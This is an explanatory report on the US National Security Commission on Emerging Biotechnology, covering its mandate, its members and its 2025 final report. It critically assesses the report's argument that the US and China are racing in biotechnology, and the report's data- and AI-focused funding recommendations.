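# The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology and Its Treatment of AI

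## What the Commission is and what its report says

The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB) is a temporary advisory body in the legislative branch of the US government. Congress created it in December 2021 to study how the engineering of living things affects national security and to recommend how the government should respond. The Commission published its final report, *Charting the Future of Biotechnology*, in April 2025. In it, the Commission makes 49 recommendations to Congress and calls for at least $15 billion in federal funding over five years. The report discusses artificial intelligence throughout, mainly as the tool biologists are using to shift their field from discovery to design.

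### Mandate and members

Congress established the Commission in section 1091 of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2022. Congress passes an NDAA every year to set defense policy, and it gave the Commission the military purpose of examining how emerging biotechnology bears on the "current and future missions and activities of the Department of Defense."

The same section lists twelve matters for review. Most concern competitiveness, investment, technological advantage, the workforce and data sharing. Three relate more closely to safety: the risks of military uses of biotechnology; its ethical, legal, social and environmental aspects; and international standards, including those for "digital biosecurity." The list does not mention AI, which was included under the phrase "associated technologies." So the Commission's emphasis on defense and rivalry came from Congress.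 The commissioners still had a good deal of latitude, because the last item covers anything else they found relevant to national security.

Congress provided for twelve seats. The chair and the senior minority member of each chamber's Armed Services Committee each filled two, one with a sitting legislator and one with an outsider, and the four party leaders in the House and Senate each filled one. The Commission's page *About the Commissioners* lists eleven members. Four are in Congress. They are the chair, Senator Todd Young, an Indiana Republican; Senator Alex Padilla and Representative Ro Khanna, both California Democrats; and Representative Stephanie Bice, an Oklahoma Republican. The seven from outside Congress include Michelle Rozo, the vice chair; Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google; and Angela Belcher of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Of the other four, Dawn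 Meyerriecks was a deputy director of the Central Intelligence Agency, Dov Zakheim was the Pentagon's comptroller, Alexander Titus worked on biotechnology in the Pentagon's research office, and Paul Arcangeli ran the staff of the House Armed Services Committee.

Jason Kelly, who heads the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, chaired the Commission before Young. He led it for its first eighteen months and then returned to his company, according to *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology Selects Senator Todd Young as Chair* (2024). His departure probably explains why there are eleven commissioners and not twelve.

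### How it worked and what force it has

Congress originally wanted an interim report within one year and a final report within two. *Charting the Future of Biotechnology* (Frazer, Moss and Evans, 2025), a set of slides by Commission staff, dates the Commission's establishment to March 2023, more than a year after the law passed. The interim report followed in December 2023. By the time legislators introduced the BioTech Innovation and National Security Continuation Act in 2024, the deadline for the final report was three years, and the bill proposed adding six months.

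For the final report, the commissioners and their staff interviewed more than 1,800 people from over 30 countries, visited sites across the United States and read both classified and unclassified material. All the commissioners reviewed the text and adopted it unanimously. In a divided Congress, agreement between two Republicans and two Democrats matters politically. It is weaker evidence that the report's forecasts are right, because a text that eleven people must all accept tends to leave out anything one of them objects to. A classified annex gives more detail on how policymakers should prioritize biotechnology. Only people with a clearance and a need to know can read it, so outsiders cannot check any part of the report's case that depends on it.

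The Commission's recommendations are not binding. Section 1091 makes it a "legislative advisory committee," so a proposal takes effect only if Congress passes a law or an agency acts on powers it already has. The Congressional Research Service (2025), in *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology*, told legislators that they "might consider" the recommendations. The Commission has unusual access to Congress because four of its members can introduce bills. It also planned from the start to spend the eighteen months after publication helping its proposals through Congress, and more than a dozen of them were included in the NDAA for fiscal year 2026.

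Under Section 1091, the Commission ends eighteen months after its final report, and it now gives that date as December 2026. It was still publishing in its last months. *NSCEB Publishes Paper on How Biotechnology Can Secure America's Fertilizer Supply* (Bergeson, 2026) describes a paper the Commission released on October 15, 2026.

### The terms

The Commission's *Technical Glossary* (2025) defines biotechnology as any application of science and engineering that uses living organisms, their parts or their products, a definition broad enough to include brewing. It defines *emerging* biotechnology more narrowly, as the design and engineering of living systems and their parts. An example is rewriting a microbe's genes so that it produces a drug. The Commission calls the combination of AI and biotechnology AIxBio for short.

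*Introduction to AI and Biotech* (2024), a white paper by Commission staff, describes two types of AI model that matter in AIxBio. A large language model (LLM), such as the one behind ChatGPT, is trained mainly on text and answers in plain language, so anyone can ask it questions. A biologist might ask why an experiment keeps failing. A biological design tool is trained on biological data, such as genetic sequences, microscope images or the three-dimensional structures of molecules. Scientists use it to predict how a molecule or organism will behave, or to design a new one. In January 2024 the staff judged that untrained users could not use such tools, because running them required a grounding in both biology and computer science.

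AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, is the best-known tool of this kind. A protein is a long chain of small molecules that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what it does. Over decades of laboratory work, researchers had found the structures of about 100,000 unique proteins, out of billions of known sequences, and deposited the carefully checked results in one public database. AlphaFold learned from those results, and scientists have since used it to predict hundreds of millions more structures. AlphaFold worked because researchers had built that database, which explains much of the Commission's interest in data.

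Gene synthesis turns a digital design into physical DNA. A customer sends a company a sequence, written in the four letters of the genetic code, and the company builds the matching molecule. Laboratories can also buy a machine for tens of thousands of dollars and make the DNA themselves. In the glossary, gene synthesis screening includes checking whether the sequences or the customer raise concerns, checking whether the DNA produced matches the order, and determining who must act when something looks wrong.

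Biosafety, biosecurity and biodefense are easy to confuse. In a laboratory that holds a dangerous virus, biosafety guards against accidental exposure or release, through measures such as sealed suits, filtered air and rules for handling waste. Biosecurity guards against theft and deliberate misuse, through locks, staff vetting and an inventory of the vials. The Commission's definition of biosecurity also covers "related information and/or technology," so it includes an AI model that could help someone design a pathogen. Biodefense means preparing for, detecting and responding to outbreaks, whether natural, accidental or deliberate.

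Two further terms come from the study of AI risk. Uplift is the extra ability to cause harm that a person gains from an AI system, beyond what a search engine, textbook or colleague would have given them. AI safety is work to prevent severe harm from AI, either because people misuse it or because a system acts against human intentions.

### The final report

The Commission describes its strategy as two tracks: "make America innovate faster, and slow China down." Elsewhere it uses the words "promote" and "protect." It groups its 49 recommendations under six "pillars." In 18 of them, the Commission writes that Congress "must" act, and in the other 31 that it "should."

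| Pillar | Recommendations | Of which "must" | An example of a "must" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Make biotechnology a national priority | 3 | 1 | A National Biotechnology Coordination Office in the Executive Office of the President |
| 2. Mobilize the private sector | 13 | 6 | An Independence Investment Fund for technology startups |
| 3. Use biotechnology for defense | 10 | 3 | Rules to keep US capital out of certain Chinese biotechnology |
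| 4. Out-innovate competitors | 9 | 4 | A Web of Biological Data, run by the Department of Energy, as a single point of entry to high-quality data |
| 5. Build the workforce | 7 | 3 | Biotechnology training across federal agencies |
| 6. Work with allies | 7 | 1 | A place for biotechnology in a State Department technology fund |
| Total | 49 | 18 | |

Business takes the largest share of the "must" items, a third of which are in the second pillar alone. The Commission devotes one recommendation to safety, the last in the fourth pillar, where it writes that Congress must direct the executive branch to advance "safe, secure, and responsible" research and innovation. Two other recommendations are related to safety, one on ethical principles for military use and one on international norms.

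The Commission says its main recommendation is that the government spend at least $15 billion over five years to draw more private capital into the industry. The commissioners warn that spending less risks holding back US innovation. This recommendation is unnumbered and appears before the list of the others.

The Commission also sets out four principles. The United States should promote its own biotechnology, become the partner that other countries prefer, and use national security tools to protect its innovation and industrial base. It should also work with other countries on standards for biosafety and biosecurity, "including China where prudent." This last principle is in some tension with the aim of slowing China down, and it does not specify who decides what is prudent.

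The Commission defines national security broadly, including economic competitiveness, health, food and energy as well as military matters, so fertilizer and AI training data can both become security questions. Giving an issue a national-security framing means treating it this way, chiefly as a matter of defense, economic strength and rivalry between states.

The commissioners left biodefense as a whole to others, including the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, reasoning that biological threats exist with or without biotechnology. That is a fair reason to say little about pandemic preparedness in general, but it does not apply to the misuse of AI to design organisms, which falls under the Commission's own definition of emerging biotechnology.

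The Commission's website carries revised editions from September 2025 and July 2026, both still dated April 2025 on the cover. Quotations follow the July 2026 edition. The revisions do not seem to change anything important. The two editions have identical opening pages and differ in total length by 45 characters, though even a difference that small could include a corrected figure. Nine days after the original was published, the Congressional Research Service described it with the same 49 recommendations, four principles and $15 billion.

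### Two forerunners

The Commission was modeled on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up in 2018 with fifteen members and Eric Schmidt as chair. The AI commission dissolved in October 2021, less than three months before Congress passed the law that created the biotechnology commission. In section 1091 of that law, Congress reused the central wording of the AI commission's mandate, asking the new commission how to advance biotechnology so as to "comprehensively address the national security and defense needs of the United States."

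Schmidt also chairs the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit that makes recommendations on American competitiveness in AI and other new technologies. In April 2023, the month the Commission began its research, the nonprofit published a *National Action Plan for U.S. Leadership in Biotechnology* (2023), which contains much of the Commission's later program. One of the plan's proposals is headed "Treat Genomic Data as a Strategic Resource," and a group of the Commission's recommendations is called "Treat Biological Data as a Strategic Resource." Both documents recommend a larger role for the national laboratories, public investment in manufacturing, visas for foreign talent, a coalition of allies and limits on Chinese firms. The overlap suggests that a good part of the program was in circulation before the Commission's 1,800 interviews began. It does not prove that the Commission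 copied the plan, since President Biden's 2022 executive order on the bioeconomy had already put biomanufacturing on the government's agenda.

The two documents differ on safety. The Special Competitive Studies Project made biosecurity one of three "moonshots," the most ambitious items in its plan. It proposed a national "Medshield" under the Department of Defense that would combine global monitoring for biological threats with rapid vaccines and treatments. The plan also has a chapter called "Run Faster with Guardrails," which includes measures to protect people from biological attacks and accidents and to keep American advances away from rivals.

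They also differ on where the United States stands. In 2023 the Special Competitive Studies Project called the country the global leader in genetic engineering and molecular biology, with China close behind. The Commission took much the same view at first. In the letter that opens the final report, Young and Rozo write that they still placed the United States ahead "a little over a year ago" but now believe it is falling behind in key areas.

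## The argument that biotechnology is a race with China

The Commission's change of mind about where the United States stands is part of a larger argument, which gives the final report its urgency. The Commission never sets the argument out step by step, but its executive summary and introduction contain all the steps:

1. AI is turning biology from a field of discovery into a field of design.
2. A "ChatGPT moment" for biotechnology is coming.
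3. The country that reaches it first will keep its lead.
4. China is close to reaching it.
5. So the United States has about three years to act, by speeding itself up and slowing China down.

There is good evidence that AI is changing biology and that China has risen fast. There is much weaker evidence that a lost lead can never be regained, and the deadline depends on that claim.

### From discovery to design

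The Commission says biology is about to reach the stage that chemistry reached in the 1880s, when chemical engineering produced plastics and synthetic fibers, and that physics reached in the 1940s, with the atomic bomb and the semiconductor. At this stage, a field's engineers can decide what they want and reliably make it.

The best examples come from the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper won their share for AlphaFold's predictions, and David Baker for using computers to design proteins with new functions, which is closer to what the Commission means by design. The Commission also cites Insilico Medicine, a company with laboratories in Hong Kong, which said in 2023 that it had produced the first drug generated entirely by AI.

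Later results are encouraging but early. *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) reports a higher success rate for drug programs that use AI, a "tantalizing benefit" that so far appears among small companies. Roland works for IQVIA, which runs clinical trials for drug makers and analyzes data on them. Meanwhile, the time needed to develop a drug grew in 2025, matching the longest of the past decade. AI may be helping companies choose better molecules without yet shortening human trials.

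The first premise is not yet fully true. The Commission concedes that biology "is not yet fully engineerable," and about a third of the money it requests, $5 billion of $15.1 billion, would pay for a research program to make biotechnology "predictably engineerable."

### The "ChatGPT moment"

The Commission's executive summary uses the phrase "ChatGPT moment" without defining it, but a line in the introduction suggests a meaning. Computers once required specialized coding skills and now anyone can use them, and the Commission expects that people will soon be able to engineer biology "just as easily." On this reading, the moment would be a change in who can use the technology. That is roughly what happened in November 2022, when OpenAI added a simple chat window to a kind of language model that researchers already had.

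The comparison works less well once a design has to become a product. ChatGPT spread quickly because software costs little to copy. In its chapter on the private sector, the Commission says that scaling up a software company is "as simple as buying more computers and hiring more people." A biotechnology company has to prove that its design works, build the means to manufacture it and, in many cases, win a regulator's approval. Even a perfect cancer drug designed by an AI model would still need years of trials. A sudden advance in design is therefore plausible, but sudden dominance of an industry is much less so. Military uses might be an exception, since a government building a weapon doesn't need customers or a drug regulator's approval.

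The vagueness causes another problem. Without some test for when the moment has arrived, nobody can check which country is nearer to it.

### How close China is

The Commission relies instead on signs of China's general progress. The most striking is the country's share of the world's most highly cited papers on synthetic biology, the branch of biotechnology that designs and builds new biological parts. According to the Commission, Chinese researchers' share rose from 13% in 2010 to 60% in 2023, while US researchers' share fell from 45% to 7%.

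These figures come from the Critical Technology Tracker, a database run by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank. ASPI ranks countries by their share of highly cited papers, which Coughter's summary of the method defines as the top 10%, and by the H-index, a score that combines the number of papers with the number of citations. Because the tracker covers only published research, it leaves out products, factories and anything companies keep secret.

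Zhang (2023), in *Chinese tech dominance more myth than reality*, objects that ASPI gives too little weight to the influence of particular journals and authors, and that other citation analyses put the United States well ahead in many fields. The countries' shares of all papers also differ from their shares of the top tenth. The Special Competitive Studies Project, in *Synthetic Biology*, credits the United States with 33.6% of all papers on the subject from 2012 to 2023 and China with 21.7%, though these twelve-year totals hide a late surge by China.

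None of this is enough to explain a reversal as large as the one ASPI found. China still ranked first in synthetic biology in ASPI's 2025 update, according to *China leads research in 90% of crucial technologies* (You, 2025). The Commission overstates the finding only in the title of its chart, which refers to "biotechnology research publications" in general. *ASPI's critical tech tracker updates*, published on ASPI's commentary site, The Strategist, covered seven fields of biotechnology and described a "tight race."

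The other well-known figure is that Chinese companies launched 3% of clinical trials in 2013 and 28% in 2023. The Commission's endnote cites a think tank report, while its chart cites the original source, IQVIA Institute's *Global Trends in R&D 2024* (2024). The institute counted industry-sponsored trials from Phase I (usually the first tests in people) to Phase III (the large final ones), including some that were planned but had not yet begun, and sorted them by the location of each company's headquarters. The count covers conventional chemical drugs as well as engineered cells, so it measures how active Chinese drug companies are but is weak evidence of their skill with AI.

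China's share of clinical trial starts rose by 25 percentage points, to nine times its earlier level, but the Commission titled its chart "Chinese Clinical Trials Increased 25% Within Ten Years." The chart also plots other countries, which the Commission does not discuss. European companies fell from 38% of trial starts to 23%, and Japanese companies from 11% to 4%. The American share fell from 37% to 34%, according to slides by Aitken (2024). So 22 of the 25 points that China gained correspond to losses in Europe and Japan, and only three to losses in the United States.

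China's starting share also depends on how trials are counted. Fierce Biotech reported another IQVIA count, from 22 trial registries, in which China already had 8% of trial starts in 2013. KorMedi's *Global Clinical Trials Shift from Europe to US and China* reports a count by trial location, in which China's share rose from 10% in 2019 to 15% in 2023, while North America's rose from 19% to 23%.

More recent figures do not show China pulling ahead on every measure. Drug Store News reported IQVIA's numbers for 2024. Verst (2026), testifying to a House committee on behalf of IQVIA, compared the countries where Phase I trials start. China Services Info's *Efforts in drug innovation bear fruit as nation sees record approvals* cites a count of firms involved in drug research by the data company Citeline.

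| What is counted | Year | United States | China | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial starts, by company headquarters | 2023 | 34% | 28% | IQVIA Institute |
| Trial starts, by company headquarters | 2024 | 35% | 30% | Drug Store News |
| Phase I trial starts, by country of trial | 2025 | 27% | 35% | Verst |
| Companies in drug research | 2026 | 41% | 19% | China Services Info |

IQVIA's later, revised figures put China at 30% in 2023 as well, so the Chinese share did not grow in 2024. More than 80% of the Chinese companies' trials that year had sites only in China. American companies started more trials in 2025 than in 2024, and Chinese companies started fewer, according to IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026). China's clearest lead is in Phase I, where it overtook the United States in 2021. Verst calls the growth in Chinese Phase I trials "by China – for China" and attributes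 it mainly to young Chinese companies testing their own discoveries at home.

Most of the drugs China sells abroad are improvements on existing ones. In testimony to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, Groenewegen Lau (2025) cited a survey of drugs that Chinese companies had licensed to others, in which only 10.5% were the first of their class. Western buyers were still paying for complex drugs rather than cheap copies. China therefore looks like a very capable follower. It can win markets in that position and may later become a leader, but the evidence does not show that it is close to a breakthrough that nobody else can match.

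Only one of the Commission's main indicators is directly about AI. It is that BioMap, a company founded by the chief executive of the Chinese technology firm Baidu, announced the first AI model for the life sciences with more than 100 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. The Commission cites BioMap's own website for this. A model with many parameters may still predict or design badly. Tests of American and Chinese models on the same biological tasks would be far better evidence, but the Commission offers none alongside the BioMap example.

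The Commission is also inconsistent about who is ahead. It warns against "falling further behind" in its executive summary, but writes in its first chapter, "For now, the United States enjoys the global lead in biotechnology." Both can be true if the United States leads overall and trails in particular fields, which is roughly consistent with the numbers. But then there are many contests with different leaders, and it is hard to see how one country could win all of them at a single moment.

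### Whether a lost lead stays lost

The Commission writes that if China reaches biotechnology's ChatGPT moment first, "no matter how fast we run, we will never catch up." Most of the argument's urgency comes from this claim that the loss would be permanent. Coming second would be harmful even if the United States could recover, but if it never could, almost any sacrifice to come first would be justified.

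The history of the industry counts against the claim that an early lead is permanent. American scientists founded modern biotechnology in the 1970s, and the United States led it for decades, with more companies, patents and Nobel laureates than any other country. China could not be overtaking it now if early leads were permanent, so evidence that China has caught up is also evidence that leads do not last. A defender of the Commission can reply that AI will make the next lead different in kind, but has to explain how.

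The Commission's own examples also suggest that a country can regain a lost lead. Americans were the first to fly, fell behind in military aviation before the First World War, and recovered in time to gain enormous advantages in the Second. Semiconductors, the Commission's main precedent, were also an American invention, but in recent years the United States "all but lost the ability to produce leading-edge chips." In 2022, Congress passed the CHIPS and Science Act to encourage production at home and among allies, and the Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced chip technology to China. The Commission writes that the United States has "again become a global hub" and that China's progress has slowed. Whether or not that is accurate, it describes a country recovering lost ground. The Commission urges early action to avoid "a CHIPS Act–sized investment to catch up," which implies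 that catching up would be expensive but possible.

Chips are also a poor guide to biotechnology because the chip industry is more concentrated. Export controls on chips can work because only a few companies make the most advanced equipment. The Commission describes biotechnology as "less consolidated," with breakthroughs regularly coming from startups, and calls its supply chains "particularly diffuse." This makes it harder for the United States to slow China down and for China to shut the United States out.

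Much of the value in biotechnology lies in people, data and know-how, and the Commission gives many examples of these crossing borders. More than 80% of the Chinese students who earn doctorates abroad go home. The Chinese company BGI acquired sequencing technology by buying the American firm Complete Genomics. When Huafon, also Chinese, bought DuPont's biomaterials business in 2022, US officials set conditions to limit the transfer of intellectual property, but Huafon obtained it anyway. The Commission presents such cases as reasons for tighter protection. They are also evidence that knowledge in this field is hard to contain, and American companies could presumably learn from a Chinese breakthrough too.

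Early leads sometimes last, usually because the leader has something latecomers cannot get. A patent keeps rivals out, but only for about twenty years, and the inventor must publish the invention to get one. Manufacturing experience is probably a stronger advantage. The Commission reports that WuXi AppTec, China's leading contract manufacturer of drugs, can solve some of the hardest production problems in as little as a week. In a survey of 117 senior American industry and academic figures, reported in Pharma Manufacturing's *US biotech leadership at risk as China dominates manufacturing* (2026), respondents rated China ahead on manufacturing scale, contract capacity and raw materials. Such advantages take years to build and to erode, so they fit poorly with the idea of one decisive moment.

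A better argument for a lasting lead is based on the speed of development. Rostoum (2026), in *Allies in Innovation*, argues that countries are competing to complete the "design-build-test-learn cycle" most quickly and reliably. A team designs a molecule or microbe, makes it, tests it and uses the results to improve the next design. The results can also train an AI model that proposes the next design. A country with more laboratories and factories would collect more data, build better models and choose better experiments, so its advantage might grow with every cycle. Rostoum warns that China could establish "irreversible dominance."

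This mechanism is real, and the Commission would have made a stronger case by explaining it. But the advantage keeps growing only if rivals cannot get similar data or copy the models, and if each new batch of data is as useful as the last. AlphaFold's developers trained it on a public database and published their method. A first mover would gain most from a large collection held privately by a state or a company, because rivals would find it harder to match.

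The race view does not, however, depend on the claim that the United States could never catch up. Suppose the country fell ten years behind in a technology important to weapons, medicine and food, and a crisis over Taiwan came in the eighth year. Being able to catch up later would help little. China has treated biotechnology as a priority for nearly two decades and has made real progress, and lost factories and skills take a long time to rebuild. A government could reasonably pay to insure itself against that risk. This is the strongest argument for the race view, and it supports steady investment more than it supports the Commission's deadline.

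### Three years and two tracks

The Commission writes that the United States must act swiftly within three years "to remain competitive," but its executive summary gives no calculation for that number. More than half of that time has passed. Some readers took the number as a forecast, including BioCentury, whose *U.S. risks ceding biotech to China, commission warns* (2025) said the United States would lose its preeminence within three years unless the government acted urgently.

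BioCentury also noted that the Commission finished its report before the Trump administration froze billions of dollars in biomedical research funding to elite universities and pushed out a quarter of the staff of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves new drugs. If the cycle of design and testing decides the race, those cuts slowed the United States.

Speeding up American biotechnology and slowing China's down need different justifications. Better medicines and crops are worth having whoever leads, so the case for speeding up barely depends on the race argument. Regulatory reform, for example, doesn't require either country to hold the other back. Asimov Press' *China's Clinical Trial Boom* suggests that China's own reforms, which made it easier for companies to use good foreign trial results, help explain why its trials grew from around 600 a year in 2017 to nearly 2,000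 in 2023. Verst also recommends reforms in the United States. Many small companies hold their first trials abroad because an American application takes so much time and money to prepare, and the FDA could ask for less at that stage without making trials unsafe.

Slowing China down, through measures such as export controls and bans on Chinese suppliers, is harder to justify because it also harms Americans. It makes most sense if China's gains are America's losses. BioCentury observed that the Commission treats biotechnology as a "zero-sum game."

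### The case for interdependence

Critics of that view think Americans gain from Chinese biotechnology. Scott Moore and Abigail Coplin, in ChinaFile's *Closing the U.S. to Chinese Biotech Would Do Far More Harm* (2022), argue that progress in biotechnology depends more on international collaboration than it does in other high-tech industries, and especially on ties between the United States and China. Companies seem to agree. According to Fierce Biotech's *Biopharma funding dropped 20% in 2025* (2026), the number of takeovers and licensing deals involving Chinese firms rose from 71 in 2024 to 94 in 2025, and North American or European companies took part in 73% of them. Such deals can allow American companies to sell drugs discovered in China and American patients to be treated with them.

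The Commission reports that 79% of the US biopharmaceutical companies surveyed in 2024 depend on Chinese contractors for some of their manufacturing, and it calls the industry "utterly reliant" on WuXi AppTec. MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, uses the same figure to argue that cutting such ties could slow innovation on all sides.

The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an American trade group, conducted the survey among its members. It received 133 responses from 124 companies, most of them small, according to FLCube's *BIO Survey Highlights Extensive Dependence on Chinese CDMOs in Life Sciences*. The 79% is the share with at least one contract or product supported by a Chinese manufacturer, and only around 9% had 25 or more. The survey asked about any Chinese contractor, as Fierce Pharma's *BIO survey to elucidate US biopharma's reliance on Chinese CDMOs* explains,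 so the result does not show how many companies rely on WuXi AppTec. CSIS's *Understanding the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology Report*, a summary from a Washington think tank, applies the 79% to all US pharmaceutical companies, not just the companies surveyed.

Defenders of the race view reply that China could withhold goods the US depends on to put pressure on it. The Commission notes that in late 2024 China cut off American access to gallium and germanium, two minerals used to make semiconductors. This is better evidence that China is willing to cut off supplies than that doing so causes serious harm. The Commission cites an estimate that a complete restriction would cost the US economy $3.4 billion, about a hundredth of one percent of its annual output. But losing a cancer drug would hurt people in ways that output does not measure, and a hospital cannot always substitute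 another.

The Commission also argues that Chinese companies sell at prices "that have no floor," which would make interdependence unstable. If subsidized competitors drive American manufacturers out of business, buyers lose their choice of suppliers and come to depend on one country. Critics can answer that China also depends on foreign buyers and would lose their business by cutting them off. That risk might restrain Beijing in an ordinary trade dispute, but it would probably matter much less in a war.

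Drug makers' fears give some support to each side. BioCentury's *Anti-China bills portend massive blow to biotech* (2024) describes a survey in which an overwhelming majority of biotechnology companies expected setbacks if Congress restricted their Chinese contractors. Their main concern was replacing the manufacturing capacity. A quick ban would therefore do damage, and so would a Chinese embargo, for the same reason. The danger depends on how long each product would take to move to another supplier and whether patients could wait. A count of companies with at least one Chinese contract doesn't measure this, because it treats a firm that could switch in a month the same as one that would need years.

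## AI as a use for biological data and automated laboratories

The Commission wants to speed up American biotechnology by tightening the cycle of designing, building and testing that might give a country a lasting lead. In its final report, it asks the government to gather more biological data, format them for AI models, and fund robotic laboratories that produce more data. Its seven recommendations on this would cost about $8.7 billion over five years, more than half of the money it requests. An eighth recommendation would keep sensitive data from China. The Commission treats biological data mainly as an asset that a rival may take, and gives little attention to data that could be dangerous in anyone's hands.

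### How the loop works

In its appendices, the Commission calls the steps of this cycle "model," "make" and "measure." Suppose a company wants a microbe that produces more of a drug. Its scientists measure the output of a few thousand variants and train a model to predict output from genetic sequence. They use the model to score millions of sequences that nobody has made, then pick a few hundred for robots to build and test. The scientists add the results, including the failures, to the training data, which should improve the next round of predictions.

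AI speeds up research mostly by letting researchers skip experiments that would have failed. Biology has too many possibilities to test one by one. According to the Commission, a single protein could fold into 10^300 shapes, and listing them all would take longer than the age of the universe.

Automation matters because AI models need many measurements made in the same way. NSCEB's *Driving AIxBio Innovation Through Data and Standardization* (2024) notes that even the angle at which a person holds a pipette can change a result. Robots are more consistent and use less material for each data point. But they are expensive, and they are less flexible than people because a laboratory that wants to measure something new may have to buy equipment and rearrange its floor. Manual work will probably remain the better choice for unusual questions.

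The Commission distinguishes two kinds of automated laboratory. In a cloud laboratory, scientists program the robots remotely, often for a fee, and still decide what to do next. In an autonomous laboratory, AI software plans the experiments, learns from them and repeats the cycle without a person. The Commission's recommendation is for cloud laboratories.

A diagram in the final report shows today's method taking years to decades and costing billions of dollars, and tomorrow's taking days to months and costing thousands. The lower figures are plausible for a round of experiments, but not for bringing a new medicine to patients.

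### Why AlphaFold's data were so useful

The Commission's main evidence for investing in data is AlphaFold, which learned from a public database called the Protein Data Bank. Each entry in the database had to meet quality requirements and include detailed metadata describing the sample and how the scientists measured it. Researchers could therefore treat results from many laboratories as one dataset.

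Most biological data are much messier. Laboratories may study the same thing with different instruments, so someone has to reformat the results before combining them, if they can be combined at all. In Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Foundational AI Models to Accelerate Biological Discovery* (2026), lab scientist Paramvir Dehal cites scarce and inconsistent data as reasons AI has advanced more slowly in biology than in other fields.

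Just Security's *America's Key to Biotechnology Leadership?* groups AlphaFold with ChatGPT as a model trained mainly on "found" data that nobody designed for AI. The Protein Data Bank, which AlphaFold was trained on, wasn't created for AI, but its strict rules had already given it much of what the Commission now wants from other datasets.

AlphaFold is better evidence for common standards and public sharing than for robots, because people built the data bank by hand. Protein structure was also an unusually suitable problem, because a protein's shape is fairly well defined and scientists can check it. A microbe's output, by contrast, depends on its food, the temperature and the size of the tank. A database of microbial output would have to record all of those conditions, and even then a model might predict poorly under new ones.

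### The seven recommendations

The sums below come from the Commission's five-year funding table.

| Recommendation | Agency | Task | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1a | Department of Energy | Build the Web of Biological Data | $700 million |
| 4.1b | National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department | Set standards for AI-ready data | $890 million |
| 4.1c | Department of the Interior | Sequence organisms on public lands | $355 million |
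| 4.1d | National Science Foundation (NSF) | Create a network of cloud laboratories | $80 million |
| 4.3a | Department of Energy | Open six Centers for Biotechnology | $1.2 billion |
| 4.3b | Executive Office of the President | Make biotechnology predictably engineerable | $5 billion |
| 4.3c | Executive Office of the President | Make manufacturing scale-up predictable, fast and cheap | $490 million |

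The Web of Biological Data would let researchers search many collections from one place. They now have to find, clean and merge datasets by hand, which can take months for a single question. Even the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which runs one of the world's most comprehensive genomic collections, spreads it over several databases that don't work well together. A national laboratory would manage the new system and spend two years testing it on existing datasets. It would then connect data from all federally funded sources, and perhaps later from others. The Department of Energy has some experience with shared biological data. Its Brookhaven laboratory started the repository that became the Protein Data Bank, according to *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission* by IFP, a Washington think tank.

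NIST would define "AI-ready" data. At a minimum, the data would have to be raw and include the experiment's controls and machine-readable descriptions. Software would have to be able to retrieve the data within a year of collection. After two years of trials, the government would require recipients of federal money to meet the standard for large datasets, with case-by-case exemptions. This could do a lot of good, because scientists can easily record an experiment's conditions on the day but often can't reconstruct them five years later. The requirement would also add to the work of small laboratories, which is why the Commission wants the trials first. The cost is uncertain, because the funding table gives $890 million while the appendix on standards gives $640 million for NIST's work, with no explanation of the difference.

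The sequencing program would begin in five national parks, add twenty more, and then spread to other federal lands. The Commission hopes to learn from organisms in extreme places such as Yellowstone's hot springs. US natural history collections also hold 800 million to 1 billion specimens, mostly unexamined, which could yield similar data without new fieldwork. But genomes alone would contribute little to the loop, because they describe what an organism is made from, and a model that predicts behavior also needs measurements of what the organism does.

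Cloud laboratories would supply such measurements, but they get the smallest sum of the seven, $80 million. NSF would fund at least five new ones, which leaves at most $16 million for each, and less if existing ones also receive money. The six Centers for Biotechnology would partly make up for this limited funding. The Department of Energy would spend an average of $200 million per center, place the centers within its 17 national laboratories, and give outside researchers access to supercomputers and advanced instruments.

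The $5 billion research program is by far the largest item, although the Commission says only that Congress "should" fund it. Its central problem is predicting an organism's traits from its genes. Researchers would also develop more precise editing tools, a "digital twin" that simulates a living cell, and early tests of whether a process will work at large scale. Under the Commission's plan, every selected team would receive basic funding, and teams that reached set milestones would receive more. This works best when everyone agrees on what counts as success. "Predictably engineerable" is too vague a standard for that, so the program would depend heavily on its milestones, which the Commission leaves to program managers.

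The smaller research program addresses a weakness in the loop. A microbe that thrives in a flask may fail in an industrial tank, and a model trained only on flask data lacks information about how microbes behave in tanks. The Commission would divide the $490 million among four topics: host organisms, raw materials, equipment, and basic ingredients such as amino acids.

The AlphaFold case best supports the database and the standards, which together would take about a tenth of the Commission's total budget. There is much less evidence that spending $5 billion on the larger research program would solve the problem it is meant to address.

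### What the government is doing

Federal spending on AI for science has grown quickly since the final report, and much of it resembles the Commission's plan. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told the national laboratories to develop automated, cloud-enabled laboratories and called for "world-class" scientific datasets, according to the American Institute of Physics. The Action Plan also included the proposal to sequence life on federal lands, as Hujber noted for the nonprofit SSTI.

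In November 2025, President Trump ordered the Genesis Mission, a national effort to use AI for scientific discovery. The preface to the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission*, a list of research challenges, describes the effort as combining the country's supercomputers, datasets, AI and experimental facilities. The mission aims to double scientific productivity within a decade, according to Zhang's *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026). The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) lists contributions from more than 15 agencies, which will share a platform, built by the Department of Energy, for data, computing and AI tools. The total happens to match the Commission's largest request, but it covers all of science, so biology will get only part.

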